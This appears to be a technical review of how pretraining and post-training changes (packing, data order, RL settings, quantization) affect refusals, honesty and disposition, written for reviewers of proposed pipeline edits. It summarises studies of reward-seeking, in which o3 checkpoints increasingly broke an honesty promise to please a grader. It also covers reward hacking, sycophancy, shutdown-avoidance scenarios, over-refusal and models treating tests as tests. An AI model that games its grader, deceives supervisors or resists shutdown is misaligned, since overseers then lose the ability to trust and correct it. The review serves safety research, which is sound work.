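Processors work most efficiently on sequences of equal length, but padding shorter documents with blank tokens wastes computation. Many pipelines therefore join documents end to end, with a marker between them, and cut the result into sequences of L tokens. *Fewer Truncations Improve Language Modeling* (Ding, Wang and colleagues, 2024) argues that these cuts can teach a model to assert things that its context doesn't support.

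One of the paper's examples is a report of an earthquake at 7 a.m. on Monday, followed by a summary that mentions "Monday morning". If a cut separates the two, the model trains on the summary without the sentence that supports it. Training still raises the probability of "Monday morning", so the model learns to supply a specific time without any basis. Similarly, when a cut separates a variable's definition from its use, the model learns to write code with undefined names.

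Cuts can also teach a model to rely too little on the context it does have. The paper shows this with a simplified process in which the first token is 0 or 1 at random and each later token matches it with probability 0.9. A model trained on whole sequences learns to repeat the first token 90% of the time. If cuts always separate the first token from the rest, the model learns only how often two later tokens match, which is 0.9² + 0.1² = 82% of the time. Given a whole sequence, it then repeats the first token 82% of the time instead of the correct 90%.

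Ding and colleagues' remedy, best-fit packing, cuts only documents that are longer than the window. It then takes the pieces and uncut documents from longest to shortest and puts each in the window where it leaves the least room. With a window of 8 tokens and documents of 14, 7, 5, 2 and 3 tokens, the usual method cuts three documents. Best-fit packing cuts only the longest, into pieces of 8 and 6, and fills four windows with 8, 7, 6 + 2 and 5 + 3. On a real web dataset it needed only 0.0024% more sequences than the usual method, so it adds almost no training computation.

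The researchers trained models both ways, using 13 billion weights for text and 7 billion for code. With 2,048-token windows, the results included these:

| Test | Usual cutting | Best-fit packing |
|---|---|---|
| Follows a passage that contradicts well-known facts | 45.6% | 51.0% |
| Consistency of news summaries with the article | 32.8% | 39.6% |
| Common sense and recalled facts, average of six tests | 64.4% | 64.8% |
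| Generated programs with an undefined name (lower is better) | 9.5% | 4.0% |

The average score for common sense and recalled facts barely changed, while scores for faithfulness to the context clearly improved. With 8,192-token windows, the gain in how well models followed passages shrank to 3.0 points, and the gain in summary consistency shrank to 0.8 points, which was not statistically significant. Longer windows cut fewer documents, so this problem matters most when an agent shortens the window.

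*SkyLadder* complicates this account. Its schedule starts with a 32-token window, which separates almost every claim from its support, yet the schedule raised average reading comprehension from 25.5% to 30.2%. The longer windows later in training may undo the harm, or short windows may have benefits that outweigh it. The *SkyLadder* experiments didn't test for unsupported claims, so a reviewer considering such a schedule should add a test for them.

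Trusting the prompt raises a model's score on the test of following a passage but lowers its score on Zheng and colleagues' test. A model should usually follow a document when asked what it says, but it shouldn't accept a false claim about geography just because the claim is in the prompt. A team that runs only one of these tests could mistake a general shift towards trusting the prompt for an improvement or a loss of honesty, depending on the test.

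### Masking between packed documents

Even when no document is cut, packing puts unrelated texts in the same window. Unless a mask blocks attention between documents, the model might use a recipe to help predict the computer program that follows it. Zhao, Qu and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing The Impact of Sequence Composition on Language Model Pre-Training*, trained models of 1.3 billion weights with and without such a mask. With 8,192-token windows, the mask lowered average perplexity (the exponential of the loss) from 9.07 to 8.08 and raised accuracy on factual questions from 8.0% to 11.0%, but made training 4% slower. Placing related documents together lowered perplexity less, to 8.29, without slowing training.

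Later results are mostly consistent with this. In *KORMo*'s experiments, the mask raised the average test score from 43.4% to 44.5%, and Zhu and colleagues also found that it helped. Zhao and colleagues attribute the benefit to the removal of distracting text. Zhu and colleagues suggest the mask helps because it shortens the context the model actually uses, since fewer than 1% of documents filled their 8,192-token window.

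Xu and colleagues left out the cross-document attention mask when they extended Llama's context window, because early trials suggested that the model adapted better when it could attend to the whole sequence. A mask that helps in ordinary pretraining may therefore hinder context extension. An agent that removes the mask to cut training time by 4% changes what the model learns from, even though the documents stay the same.

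None of these studies tested refusals, but a change of context length or packing could plausibly affect them through SFT, where pipelines may pack several conversations into one window. If a cut separates a harmful request from its refusal, the model trains on a refusal with no visible reason for it, which might encourage over-refusal. Without a mask, the model might also learn to refuse partly because the previous conversation ended in a refusal. Both effects are guesses, but a reviewer can check for their causes without training anything, by counting how many safety examples the new settings cut and confirming that the mask is on.

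## Judging a change in the order of training data

An agent can change the order of a model's training data without adding or removing any text. A new seed also changes the order, but at random, so the mix of text stays about the same throughout training. A deliberate reordering puts some kinds of text early in training and others late.

Changing the order of training data can affect refusals in a way that is easy to miss. In a July 2026 experiment, small models trained on different text at the very end of pretraining behaved almost identically after SFT, but after the same DPO, some had lost many more of their refusals than others.

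### Why pipelines reorder data

A curriculum presents examples in a planned order, usually from easy to hard, in the hope that the model will learn faster or better. Its value in pretraining is uncertain. *Curriculum Learning for LLM Pretraining* (2026) compares Pythia models, a public family of research models, trained on the same text in random order and in three orders based on linguistic difficulty. The curricula made training more stable in the smaller models, but the difference narrowed in larger ones. Sorting the text by difficulty also partly sorted it by source, so an edit described as "easy to hard" can change which sources come last in training.

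Many developers also save special data for the end, in a stage called midtraining or annealing. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained their models first on 500 billion tokens of web text, then on 50 billion tokens of long web documents, higher-quality text and a small share of multiple-choice questions.

The benefit of putting good data at the end of training depends on the learning rate schedule. The *Index SLM Technical Report* (2026) compares a cosine schedule, which lowers the rate gradually throughout training, with one that holds it steady and lowers it only in the last 10%. Adding more curated data in that last 10% gave the best benchmark score with the second schedule. With the cosine schedule, it gave a slightly worse score than leaving the data unchanged, perhaps because the rate was already too low for the model to adapt.

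### How much the last data count

The AdamW formula shows why the schedule for the learning rate (η) matters, because weight decay (λ) keeps shrinking what earlier updates added. Of an update made at step i, the part that remains at the final step T is proportional to

η_i · (1 − η_{i+1}λ)(1 − η_{i+2}λ) … (1 − η_Tλ).

By the end of training, weight decay has shrunk early updates many times, while the last updates have barely shrunk but may have been tiny to begin with. If the learning rate falls linearly from η₀ to zero over T steps, with weight decay λ, the updates with the largest remaining size are those made about √(T / (η₀λ)) steps before the end. In a run of 100,000 steps with η₀ = 0.01 and λ = 0.1, that is 10,000 steps. This calculation ignores the fact that later training can also reverse what an earlier update taught.

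Measurements show a similar pattern. *Straight to Zero* (2025) tested finished models on their training batches in the original order. When the learning rate had fallen to zero, the loss was lowest on batches slightly before the final phase. When the rate had stayed constant or fallen only to a tenth of its peak, the models strongly overfitted the last batches. *Predicting Training Re-evaluation Curves Enables Effective Data Curriculums for LLMs* (2025) inserted the same high-quality data into a different tenth of each training run. The validation loss was best when the data went where the loss on re-tested training batches was lowest, which for some schedules was well before the end.

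An agent that edits only the learning rate schedule or the weight decay can therefore change which data influence the model most without changing their order. These studies measured loss, so they don't show whether refusal rates follow the same curve.

### Six models with different last data

Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026), in *Similar Models Learn Differently*, tested directly whether the last data affect refusals. They took OLMo-2-1B, an open model with a billion weights, at an early point when it had read about 49 billion tokens. They made six copies and trained each on another 500 million tokens, about 1% of what the model had already read. Each copy got one kind of text:

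- educational web pages
- web pages chosen with a different quality filter
- normative text, such as rules for AI models and surveys of people's values
- safety text, made up of harmful scenarios, unsafe draft answers, and critiques or revisions of those drafts
- web pages about mathematics
- synthetic educational text

All six copies then went through the same SFT on 100,000 examples, some of which taught refusal. The DPO stage used 60,000 answer pairs from UltraFeedback, which reward helpfulness and don't target safety. Lu and colleagues ran both stages with three seeds per copy and tested the models on harmful requests from AdvBench, BeaverTails and XSTest-unsafe.

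After SFT, the web-text model refused 89.5% of the harmful requests and the safety-text model 88.2%. Their instruction-following and capability scores were also within about a point of each other. Some of this agreement means little, because models this small score about 25% on MMLU, the same as guessing. In a joint test, the six copies' refusal rates differed slightly after SFT (F = 3.3, where the usual threshold is about 3.1) and much more after DPO (F = 16.4). But the safety-text model started slightly behind the web-text model, so a head start can't explain why it finished ahead.

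### Refusal erosion

Lu and colleagues measured how much refusal each model lost during DPO:

refusal erosion = refusal rate after SFT − refusal rate after DPO.

The web-text model's refusal rate fell 32.2 percentage points, from 89.5% to 57.3%. The safety-text model's rate fell 24.0 points, from 88.2% to 64.2%. The safety text therefore reduced the drop by 8.2 points. Comparing only the final rates would give 6.9 points, because it ignores the safety-text model's lower starting rate.

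| Harmful requests | Erosion after web text | Erosion after safety text | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | 11.7 | 8.4 | 3.3 |
| BeaverTails | 33.0 | 27.8 | 5.2 |
| XSTest-unsafe | 51.9 | 35.7 | 16.2 |
| Average | 32.2 | 24.0 | 8.2 |

These figures exclude test requests that also appeared in the sources of the safety text. About two-thirds of the average difference comes from XSTest-unsafe, which has only about 200 requests, so the benefit on another set of requests could be much smaller.

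The differently filtered web pages and the mathematics gave no protection, and the normative text gave little overall. The normative text contained more explicit refusal phrases than the safety text, so copying such phrases probably doesn't explain the result. The synthetic educational text helped a lot on XSTest-unsafe but little on AdvBench. After DPO, the overall refusal rate of the models trained on it didn't differ significantly from that of the safety-text models, so text that isn't about safety may protect refusals too.

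In the one seed that Lu and colleagues checked, DPO changed the weights of both models by about 0.17% per layer, so a smaller change doesn't explain why the safety-text model kept its refusals. This fits the earlier evidence that the direction of a change matters as well as its size, but they looked for a clear internal difference between the models and found none.

### Whether the safety text must come last

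To separate the effect of order from that of content, Lu and colleagues trained two more copies on the same billion tokens, half safety text and half differently filtered web text. The safety text came last for one copy and first for the other.

| Harmful requests | Erosion, safety text last | Erosion, safety text first |
|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | 2.6 | 12.7 |
| BeaverTails | 25.2 | 44.2 |
| XSTest-unsafe | 34.8 | 50.7 |

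The average erosion was 20.9 points with the safety text last and 35.9 with it first. Half a billion tokens of ordinary web text were enough to remove the benefit. This is the most relevant result for a reviewer because the two copies differ only in data order.

The advantage of safety text over web text also appeared with other kinds of post-training and in another model family. For the RL tests, the researchers rewarded the models for correct answers to arithmetic problems. One task was to find the greatest common divisor of two numbers, and the other, called Countdown, was to combine given numbers to reach a target. The web-text and safety-text models learned each task about equally well.

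| Post-training | Erosion after web text | Erosion after safety text |
|---|---|---|
| DPO on UltraFeedback | 32.2 | 24.0 |
| DPO on votes by human users | 9.1 | 6.8 |
| RL on greatest common divisors | 16.9 | 6.1 |
| RL on Countdown | 18.2 | 10.5 |
| DPO on UltraFeedback, Pythia model | 25.3 | 10.5 |

The Pythia models were less well matched after SFT, when the safety-text version refused 79.6% of harmful requests and the web-text version refused 84.3%. After DPO, the safety-text version refused more than the web-text version, at 69.1% compared with 59.0%.

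### Why the effect fades

Lu and colleagues repeated the comparison from later points in OLMo's training, this time counting all the test requests. The same 500 million tokens had less effect when the model had already trained on more data.

| Tokens read before the last window | Window as a share of those tokens | Refusal saved by safety text |
|---|---|---|
| 49 billion | 1.02% | 9.1 points |
| 504 billion | 0.099% | 3.0 points |
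| 4 trillion | 0.0125% | about 0.5 points |

The middle figure has a standard deviation of 4.5 points across seeds, so it could be due to chance. The later models were also further into training, which might have made them harder to influence regardless of the window's share of the training data. To check this, the researchers returned to the 49-billion-token model and shrank the window. A window of 50 million tokens, about 0.1% of the data, still had a clear effect, but one of 5 million had almost none.

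Extrapolating from a result like this to larger runs is risky, but the effect may still matter in large pipelines even though it fades. One percent of 4 trillion tokens is 40 billion, and a midtraining stage can be larger than that. In Tice and colleagues' pipeline, midtraining made up 9% of the training before SFT. A team that tests a new order on a small run should keep the last window's share of training the same as in the full run, because using the same number of tokens in both runs could make the effect look much larger or smaller than it will be.

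### What the safety text cost

The safety-text model also declined more harmless requests in the main OLMo experiment, though not in the Pythia one, and its average capability score was 0.9 points lower. A classifier that rated the harmfulness of the answers found at most a weak difference between the web-text and safety-text models. The safety text seems to have preserved a general tendency to refuse, more than an ability to tell harmful requests from harmless ones.

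Lu and colleagues also looked for changes in sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, which is closely related to honesty. The ranking of the six models depended on the scoring method, so the experiment gives no reliable evidence of an effect on sycophancy.

The refusal measurements look sound. The main method, which counts an answer as a refusal if one of ten phrases appears near its start, agreed with the WildGuard classifier on 97% to 99% of answers. The small number of pretraining runs is a greater weakness. The three seeds cover SFT, DPO and testing, and the paper describes no repeats of the last window with the same text. The reported standard deviation of 0.9 points for the main difference therefore leaves out any variation from that window. The order control and the Pythia result make it unlikely that the whole effect is due to chance, but its size is less certain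 than the tables suggest.

### When to start adding safety data

Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, studied how early in pretraining to introduce safety data. They pretrained models with 1.7 billion weights on 600 billion tokens, starting with only text that a filter had classified as safe. After 0%, 20% or 60% of training, they added harmful pages rewritten to explain the danger, along with example conversations in which an assistant refuses. In one version, they also inserted a special tag into harmful text. They trained a fourth model only on safe text.

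No single starting time for the safety data was best. With ordinary text generation, starting at 20% or 60% gave the safest models, both before and after instruction training (SFT that included refusals). The model that never got the safety data was the least safe before instruction training. After further fine-tuning on school mathematics, starting at 20% worked best.

Starting at 0% was usually best with SafeBeam, a text generation method that uses the special tag. SafeBeam keeps ten possible continuations of an answer and repeatedly discards the half that the model predicts are most likely to lead to the tag. Models that had seen the tag from the beginning probably learned more reliably what it marks. But starting at 20% or 60% made SafeBeam more protective against an algorithm that searched for text to add to a request to make the model comply.

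Models that started reading safety data earlier also read more of it, so this experiment changed timing and quantity together. Sam and colleagues point out that more data didn't consistently make models safer, so quantity can't fully explain the results. Their main safety results also appear to rest on one pretraining run per start time, with error bars from repeated sampling of answers. Refusal rates varied so much between pretraining runs in Chang and colleagues' experiment that small differences between the 20% and 60% start times may be due to chance.

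These results are consistent with Lu and colleagues' finding that safety text must come last, because once Sam and colleagues started adding safety data, they continued until the end of pretraining. All three of their start times therefore put safety data in the last window, and only the safe-text model had none there. An agent could shift the start from 0% to 20% without removing safety data from the end, but Lu and colleagues' evidence suggests that moving all of it to the beginning would be riskier.

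### Adding good examples late

Alignment pretraining means choosing pretraining data partly for its effect on the finished model's behavior. Tice and colleagues wrote synthetic documents in which AI systems face tempting opportunities, such as a chance to avoid shutdown, but act as their developers would want. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters and tested them on thousands of short scenarios, each offering a choice between two actions.

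The pretrained model chose the misaligned action 45% of the time without these documents and 9% of the time when they were spread throughout pretraining and midtraining. The documents covered the same scenarios as those questions, but the rate also fell from 40% to 6% on questions with no matching documents.

Tice and colleagues then tried adding the documents later. They trained one model on them only during midtraining, and another after midtraining, on an extra billion tokens that were half synthetic documents and half repeated midtraining data. After SFT and DPO, the model trained on the documents throughout chose the misaligned action 13.2% of the time. The model trained on them at the very end, with about a tenth as many synthetic tokens, did so 15.2% of the time. There was only one training run of each kind, so the two-point gap is weak evidence about which is better, but both rates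 are far below the 45% from before the intervention.

Adding extra documents about misbehaving AI systems throughout training left the model less misaligned after post-training than a model trained without them, while adding them late made it more misaligned. The number of documents also differed, so timing may not be the only cause, but a reviewer should be wary of any reordering that moves such documents to the end.

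Tice and colleagues' late documents made up about 0.09% of all the tokens their model was trained on. Lu and colleagues used nearly the same share and found an effect too small to distinguish from chance. Both results could be right, because the experiments differ in several ways. Tice and colleagues used a larger model, wrote documents that closely matched the test, and measured which action a model chose instead of how many refusals it kept. A share too small to protect refusals may still be large enough to change another disposition.

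### Filtering late

Removing data is different from reordering it. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) made it harder for models to learn medicine, which they used as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. They labeled medical tokens in the pretraining text and stopped the models from learning to predict them. With the best version of the filter, their largest model, which had 1.8 billion weights, needed about 7,000 times as much computing power as an unfiltered model would to reach the same loss on medical text.

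In smaller models, starting the filter 40% of the way through training made it about ten times less effective. The models had already trained on a lot of medical text, and leaving it out afterwards didn't erase what they had learned.

Data added late in training can be enough to give a model a new tendency, but filtering that starts late is a poor way to keep the model from gaining a capability. An agent might propose to save money by filtering only the midtraining data, or to put the cleanest text last and the raw text first. Either change could give a good final loss while leaving the model with knowledge that the filter was meant to keep out. Rathi and Radford's timing test covered only knowledge, so it doesn't show how late filtering would affect refusals.

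### Order within post-training

An agent can also reorder the examples in SFT or DPO. Zbib, Bazzi and Mohanna (2026), in *Arabic Safety Alignment as Selective Refusal*, studied example order while training five models to refuse harmful requests in Arabic. They built SFT files with the harmless examples first, the refusals first, the two alternating, or all the examples in random order. They scored each model by its refusal rate on harmful requests minus its refusal rate on harmless ones.

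Random order scored best in 4 of 15 comparisons, about what chance would give with four orderings. Zbib and colleagues call this a null result. They warn that their training software reshuffled the examples by default, so the order in the file may not have been the order used in training. The experiment may therefore have compared four random orders, so it can't show that order has no effect.

Some of the differences were still large. For ALLaM, trained on four harmless examples for every refusal, over-refusal ranged from 12.2% to 23.2% across the four files. When the researchers repeated their chosen SFT recipes with new seeds, the standard deviation of over-refusal was at most 0.57 points. Either the order sometimes took effect, or something else differed between the runs. In one DPO comparison with a Llama model, over-refusal was 29.5% with the harmless examples first in the file and 74.8%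 with the harmful ones first. That comparison used a single seed, and the actual training order is again unknown.

The evidence that order has an effect is better for DPO. In *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment*, Kumar, Smith and Yadav (2026) sorted pairs of safe and unsafe answers by difficulty. To measure difficulty, they had the model answer each request before DPO and checked whether its answer was closer in meaning to the safe answer or the unsafe one. A pair was easy if the model's answer was already close to the safe one. They used three model families, with the existing safety training removed, and three seeds.

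Models trained on pairs in random order gave harmful answers to 23.5% of requests on average across three tests. Sorting the pairs from easy to hard, with nothing else changed, reduced this to 19.3%. The rate fell in all nine combinations of model and test, although some of the drops were well within the variation between seeds.

Kumar and colleagues' full method reduced the rate to 9.9%, but besides sorting the data, it splits training into three stages and updates the frozen comparison model after each one. Within a stage, it draws examples from a pool that starts with the easiest pairs and grows, so the model sees those pairs more often. Only about 4 of the 13.6 points of improvement can therefore be credited to sorting alone.

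### Checking a proposed order

The reviewer should first confirm that the training run used the new order. A training program can log each example's identity and source as the model reads it, and the reviewer can compare this log with the intended order. If the software reshuffled the data, any change in the score came from something other than the intended order, such as a lucky shuffle.

The reviewer can use the same log to count how much text from each source falls in the final 1% and final 10% of pretraining, under the old order and the new one. For example, a quality filter might give low scores to pages that discuss crimes, and an agent that sorts from lowest to highest quality would then move those pages to the beginning. The total amount of text from each source would stay the same, so a summary of the dataset wouldn't reveal the move. If the agent has also changed the learning rate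 schedule, the count should cover the part of training that now has the most influence, which may not be the end.

If the last window has changed, the team needs to run every post-training stage and measure refusals after each one, because Lu and colleagues' web-text and safety-text models would both have passed a test done right after SFT.

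## Judging changes to reinforcement learning, precision and distillation

Reinforcement learning (RL) is slow because the model has to write its own answers before it can train on them. An agent can speed it up by changing the tasks, the scoring rule or the length of the answers. It can also save computing power by storing the weights less precisely, deleting some of them, or training a small model to copy a large one. A reviewer can't assume that such changes are safe just because the training tasks have nothing to do with safety. RL on arithmetic alone lowered the refusal rates of Lu and colleagues' models by 6 to 18 points.

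### The RL settings an agent would tune

In group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a common RL method, the model writes several answers to the same prompt. A grader, usually a program or another model, gives each answer a reward r, and training compares the answers with one another:

advantage = (r − group mean) / group standard deviation.

Answers with a positive advantage become more likely and the others less likely.

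Generating answers takes most of the training time, so an agent might add a small penalty for length. Suppose a model writes eight correct answers to a question, and four of them end with a 40-token warning about a doubtful assumption. With a penalty of 0.001 per extra token, the answers with the warning earn 0.96 and the others earn 1.00. GRPO subtracts the mean, 0.98, and divides by the standard deviation, 0.02, so the advantages are −1 and +1. Four wrong answers and four right ones would get the same advantages. Training therefore discourages the warning as strongly as it would discourage a mistake, although the penalty looks negligible in the settings file. Some versions of GRPO leave out the division, which keeps the penalty's effect small.

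Many pipelines also penalize the model for moving away from its starting point. They subtract β · D from the reward, where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the model and a frozen copy of it. If training ran until nothing more could be gained, the probability of each answer y would be proportional to

(its probability in the frozen copy) · e^(r(y)/β).

If two answers start out equally likely and one earns 0.1 more reward than the other, the higher-reward answer ends up with 73% of the probability when β = 0.1 and over 99% when β = 0.02. Removing the penalty altogether is a tempting edit because it saves the compute needed to run the frozen copy, but then nothing limits the effect of small accidental differences in reward. Even a strong penalty offers limited protection, because it compares the two models only on the prompts used in RL. If those are all mathematics problems, nothing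 directly prevents the model's answers to harmful requests from changing.

The mix of training tasks also matters, and can improve a model's disposition as well as damage it. *Beneficial Trait RL* (Samyani and Jozdien, 2026) repeated an OpenAI experiment that used RL on realistic scenarios to reward traits such as truthfulness and accepting correction. After 100 steps, GPT-OSS-20B, an open model, did better on scenarios from subjects outside the training set and on separate alignment tests, and was more resistant to prompts meant to give it a bad persona. Two other models improved much less. Samyani and Jozdien suspect that their synthetic data was too weak for those models, or that newer models have less room to improve. An agent that drops such tasks because they don't raise a coding score could therefore lose these gains, but the size of the loss would depend on the model.

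### Habits that nobody rewarded

A reward can strengthen a habit it never mentions if the habit tends to appear in high-scoring answers. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, describe this with an equation that the geneticist George Price developed for evolution. Let s measure how much of a trait an answer shows, and let ω be the answer's probability after an update divided by its probability before. The average level of the trait then changes by

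ΔT = Cov(ω, s),

the covariance between the two. The trait becomes more common if the answers that show it gain probability on the whole.

For example, suppose a model follows a user's hint in half of its answers. Answers that follow the hint are right 80% of the time and the others are right 20% of the time, so half of all answers are right. One update multiplies the probability of every right answer by 1.1 and of every wrong answer by 0.9. The share of answers that follow the hint rises from 50% to 0.4 × 1.1 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 53%, even though the grader checked only whether each answer was right.

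Soubki and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, a very small chat model, on multiple-choice arithmetic problems that included a hint such as "Another person suggested D", and rewarded only correct answers. The hint was right 10%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 90% of the time, depending on the run. They ran each condition with three seeds, for 100 updates per run. To measure sycophancy, they used 512 other problems with wrong hints and checked whether changing the hint changed the answer. Models trained with hints that were right at least half the time followed almost every wrong hint in the test problems.

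The grader had no bug in this experiment. Following the hint was easier than doing the arithmetic, which such a small model does poorly, and a stronger model would gain less from the hint. But the habit could spread the same way in other training runs, for example if an agent adds helpful context to prompts to make rewards rise sooner and accidentally trains the model to rely on it.

The equation is more useful for explaining a change afterwards than for predicting it, because calculating ω requires the updated model. Before the run starts, a reviewer can still sample answers from the current model, score them with the proposed grader, and check whether flattery, missing warnings or invented facts are more common among the highest-scoring answers. This kind of selection cannot act on a trait that never appears in the sampled answers. In Soubki and colleagues' simulation, which had 512 prompts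 and 16 possible actions for each, traits became more or less common according to their correlation with quality, but only if some actions showed them at the start.

### Losing the habit of admitting ignorance

Correctness checks reward a model for guessing over honestly admitting that it doesn't know. A program that compares the final answer with a key gives 1 for a match and 0 for anything else, so "I don't know" scores the same as a wrong answer. A guess with probability q of being right scores q on average, which is more than 0 even when q is tiny.

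Suppose GRPO compares a group of eight answers to a hard question, of which one is a lucky guess, five are wrong and two admit ignorance. If a correct answer earns one point and anything else earns zero, the mean reward is 0.125 and the standard deviation is about 0.33. The lucky guess gets an advantage of about +2.6, while the other seven answers all get about −0.38, including the two that admit ignorance. If wrong answers instead lost c points, admitting ignorance would earn more reward on average whenever q, the chance that a guess is right, was below c/(1 + c). With a penalty of one point, guessing would be worthwhile only when the model is right more than half the time.

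*The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning* (2025) measured how reinforcement learning (RL) changes models' responses to mathematics problems that have no answer because information is missing or ambiguous. Standard RL could cut the models' refusal rate on these problems by more than 80%, and they gave confident answers instead. Replacing 10% of the training problems with unanswerable ones restored much of the models' tendency to refuse, with little loss of accuracy on ordinary problems. The improvement extended to factual questions.

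An agent can easily remove that remedy. If all the answers to a prompt earn the same reward, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that prompt, so a common way to save time is to filter out such prompts. Once a model reliably declines the unanswerable problems, the filter would drop them all, and the answerable problems would go on rewarding guesses. A team using such a filter should exempt the unanswerable problems or measure how the model handles them throughout the run.

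### Working for the grader

RL might also teach a model to work out what its grader rewards and provide it, even when the developers want something else. Researchers call this reward-seeking, and people often confuse it with reward hacking. *Alex Meinke's Shortform* (Meinke, 2026) distinguishes the two. Reward hacking is an unintended action that earns a high reward, and it requires no reasoning about rewards. For example, an agent in a boat-racing game can steer in circles to collect points without having any concept of reward. Reward-seeking is reasoning about what would earn a high reward and acting on the conclusion. It can produce good behavior, as when a model decides not to rig a unit test because a grader would probably notice.

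Reward-seeking is hard to measure because a reward-seeking model and a well-behaved one do the same things as long as the grader rewards what the developers want. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) got around this by changing what a model believes about its grader. They fine-tuned one copy of a model on invented documents in which the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty, and another copy on matching documents with the two preferences swapped. If the copies then differ in the direction of the grader's supposed preferences, the model's behavior depends on what it believes the grader rewards.

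The researchers applied the method to checkpoints of OpenAI's o3 from a capabilities-focused RL run that included no safety training. In one coding task, the model had promised a supervisor that it would be honest, but it could finish only by breaking that promise.

| Checkpoint | Broke the promise, grader said to reward completion | Broke the promise, grader said to reward honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
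| Early in RL | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in RL | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

Each rate is based on about 300 samples. Both versions of the documents had the side effect of making the early checkpoint break its promise much less often, so the gap between the copies is more informative than either rate alone.

The same trend appeared in 14 coding tests in which the documents gave the grader and the users or developers opposite preferences in programming style, such as which kind of quotation marks to use. On average, later checkpoints followed the grader's preferences more, although the strength of the trend varied between tests. When the documents gave opposite preferences to two parties other than the grader, the model's preferences changed comparatively little over the run. This makes it less likely that later checkpoints simply learn more readily from any document. Højmark and colleagues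 also applied the method to versions of gpt-oss-120b already trained to cheat on tests. These versions shifted towards the grader's preference by an average of 86 points, compared with 33 for the unmodified model.

OpenAI has separately reported that models' reasoning about graders and tests increased during RL. But not every RL run seems to have this effect. vigji (2026), in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, tried to repeat Højmark and colleagues' experiment with Olmo 3, an open model with published checkpoints from before and after RL, and did not find the effect. The work was a course project, and Olmo 3 differs from o3 in too many ways for this result to refute the earlier one. Still, a team can't infer its own model's tendency from another team's results.

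Models sometimes recognize the conflict between grader and user as a test and choose whatever they expect the testers to favor, as GPT-5.5 did in one transcript. Training the information into the model with fine-tuning, instead of stating it in the prompt, makes this less likely but doesn't rule it out.

### Why more varied tasks might favor reward-seeking

Variety in training, which developers usually think of as a protection against narrow tricks, may encourage the broader trick of seeking reward. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by van der Weij and colleagues at Apollo, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a framework for measuring the training pressures that make a trait more or less common. The paper predicts that more varied training with the same amount of computing power favors strategies that work across many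 environments, such as seeking reward.

An earlier post, *Physics of RL*, reaches a similar conclusion with a toy model. In each environment, the model either reasons about the reward or relies on a local skill, such as a habit that suits one kind of puzzle. Both approaches improve with practice and may transfer to other environments.

In an even simpler mathematical model, suppose the trained model reasons about the reward with probability p, and that doing so initially earns g more than using the local skill. Under a basic rule from evolutionary theory, the log-odds of p, log(p/(1 − p)), rise at each step by the current difference in reward. Practice improves the local skill at speed k, so after τ steps in one environment the difference has shrunk to g·e^(−kτ).

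Now divide T steps equally among N environments, so each gets T/N. If the tendency to reason about reward carries over fully from one environment to another, and local skills don't carry over at all, the log-odds rise in total by

N · (g/k) · (1 − e^(−kT/N)).

This grows with N even though T is fixed. Local skills soon catch up and the pressure stops when there are few environments, but when there are many, the model never practices in any one of them for long enough, so reasoning about the reward keeps its advantage. The table uses g = 0.2, k = 0.1, T = 100 and a starting probability of 1 in 10,000.

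| Environments | Rise in log-odds | Final probability of reasoning about reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0 | 0.07% |
| 2 | 4.0 | 0.5% |
| 5 | 8.6 | 36% |
| 10 | 12.6 | 97% |

The conclusion depends on the assumptions about transfer. If local skills transferred as fully as reasoning about the reward, they would catch up equally fast however many environments there were, and the rise would stay at 2.0. Reasoning about the reward also needs a head start or a faster rate of improvement, because otherwise there is no advantage to amplify. *Physics of RL* acknowledges that its assumptions are unrealistic, including the assumption that practicing a task without thinking about reward doesn't help when the model does think about it. One commenter on the post pointed out that arithmetic generalizes well too, so variety should also favor skills that developers want.

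This isn't a reason to reject a broader task mix. But if an AI agent spreads the same number of RL steps over ten times as many tasks, the theory predicts more reward-seeking, and rising scores on every task wouldn't show whether it had occurred. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, point to another part of the training history worth recording. Agents that do well in training often pursue unintended goals elsewhere, so Brown and Young trained agents on one or more tasks in sequence, in over 100 different pipelines, and tested them in more than 250 unfamiliar environments.

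### How much RL runs differ by chance

A team comparing two RL runs also needs to know how much runs of the same recipe can differ. In an extreme example, Zhong (2026, *Self-reward can elicit diverse model personas*) trained Qwen3.5-2B 60 times on questions mostly about itself, and after each answer asked the model to choose its own reward from 0 to 9. The runs started from the same weights and used the same prompts in the same order. Before training, the model always denied having feelings. Afterwards, many versions claimed to have them, one became a party loyalist, and another praised its own answers as "complete and well-structured".

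Zhong calls this a toy project, and its runs can diverge unusually far because the reward has no outside standard. Runs rewarded against an answer key should be more alike in the behaviors the key checks. But the key doesn't constrain other behaviors, which are the ones a reviewer is trying to measure, so comparing one RL run of the old recipe with one of the new is a poor basis for a decision.

### Rounding and deleting weights

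Developers can shrink a finished model by quantization, which stores each weight in fewer bits. Sixteen bits allow 65,536 different values and four bits allow only 16, so quantization rounds each weight to the nearest available value. The model then takes up less memory and usually runs faster.

Rounding adds a small error to every score the model computes, which matters most when two options score nearly the same. Suppose a model scores the first word of a refusal 0.06 higher than the first word of a helpful answer, and rounding changes that difference by a random amount with a standard deviation of 0.1. The preference would reverse about 27% of the time. If the refusal led by a full point, rounding would almost never reverse it. Margins are probably wide for plainly harmful requests and narrower for disguised ones and for harmless ones that sound dangerous.

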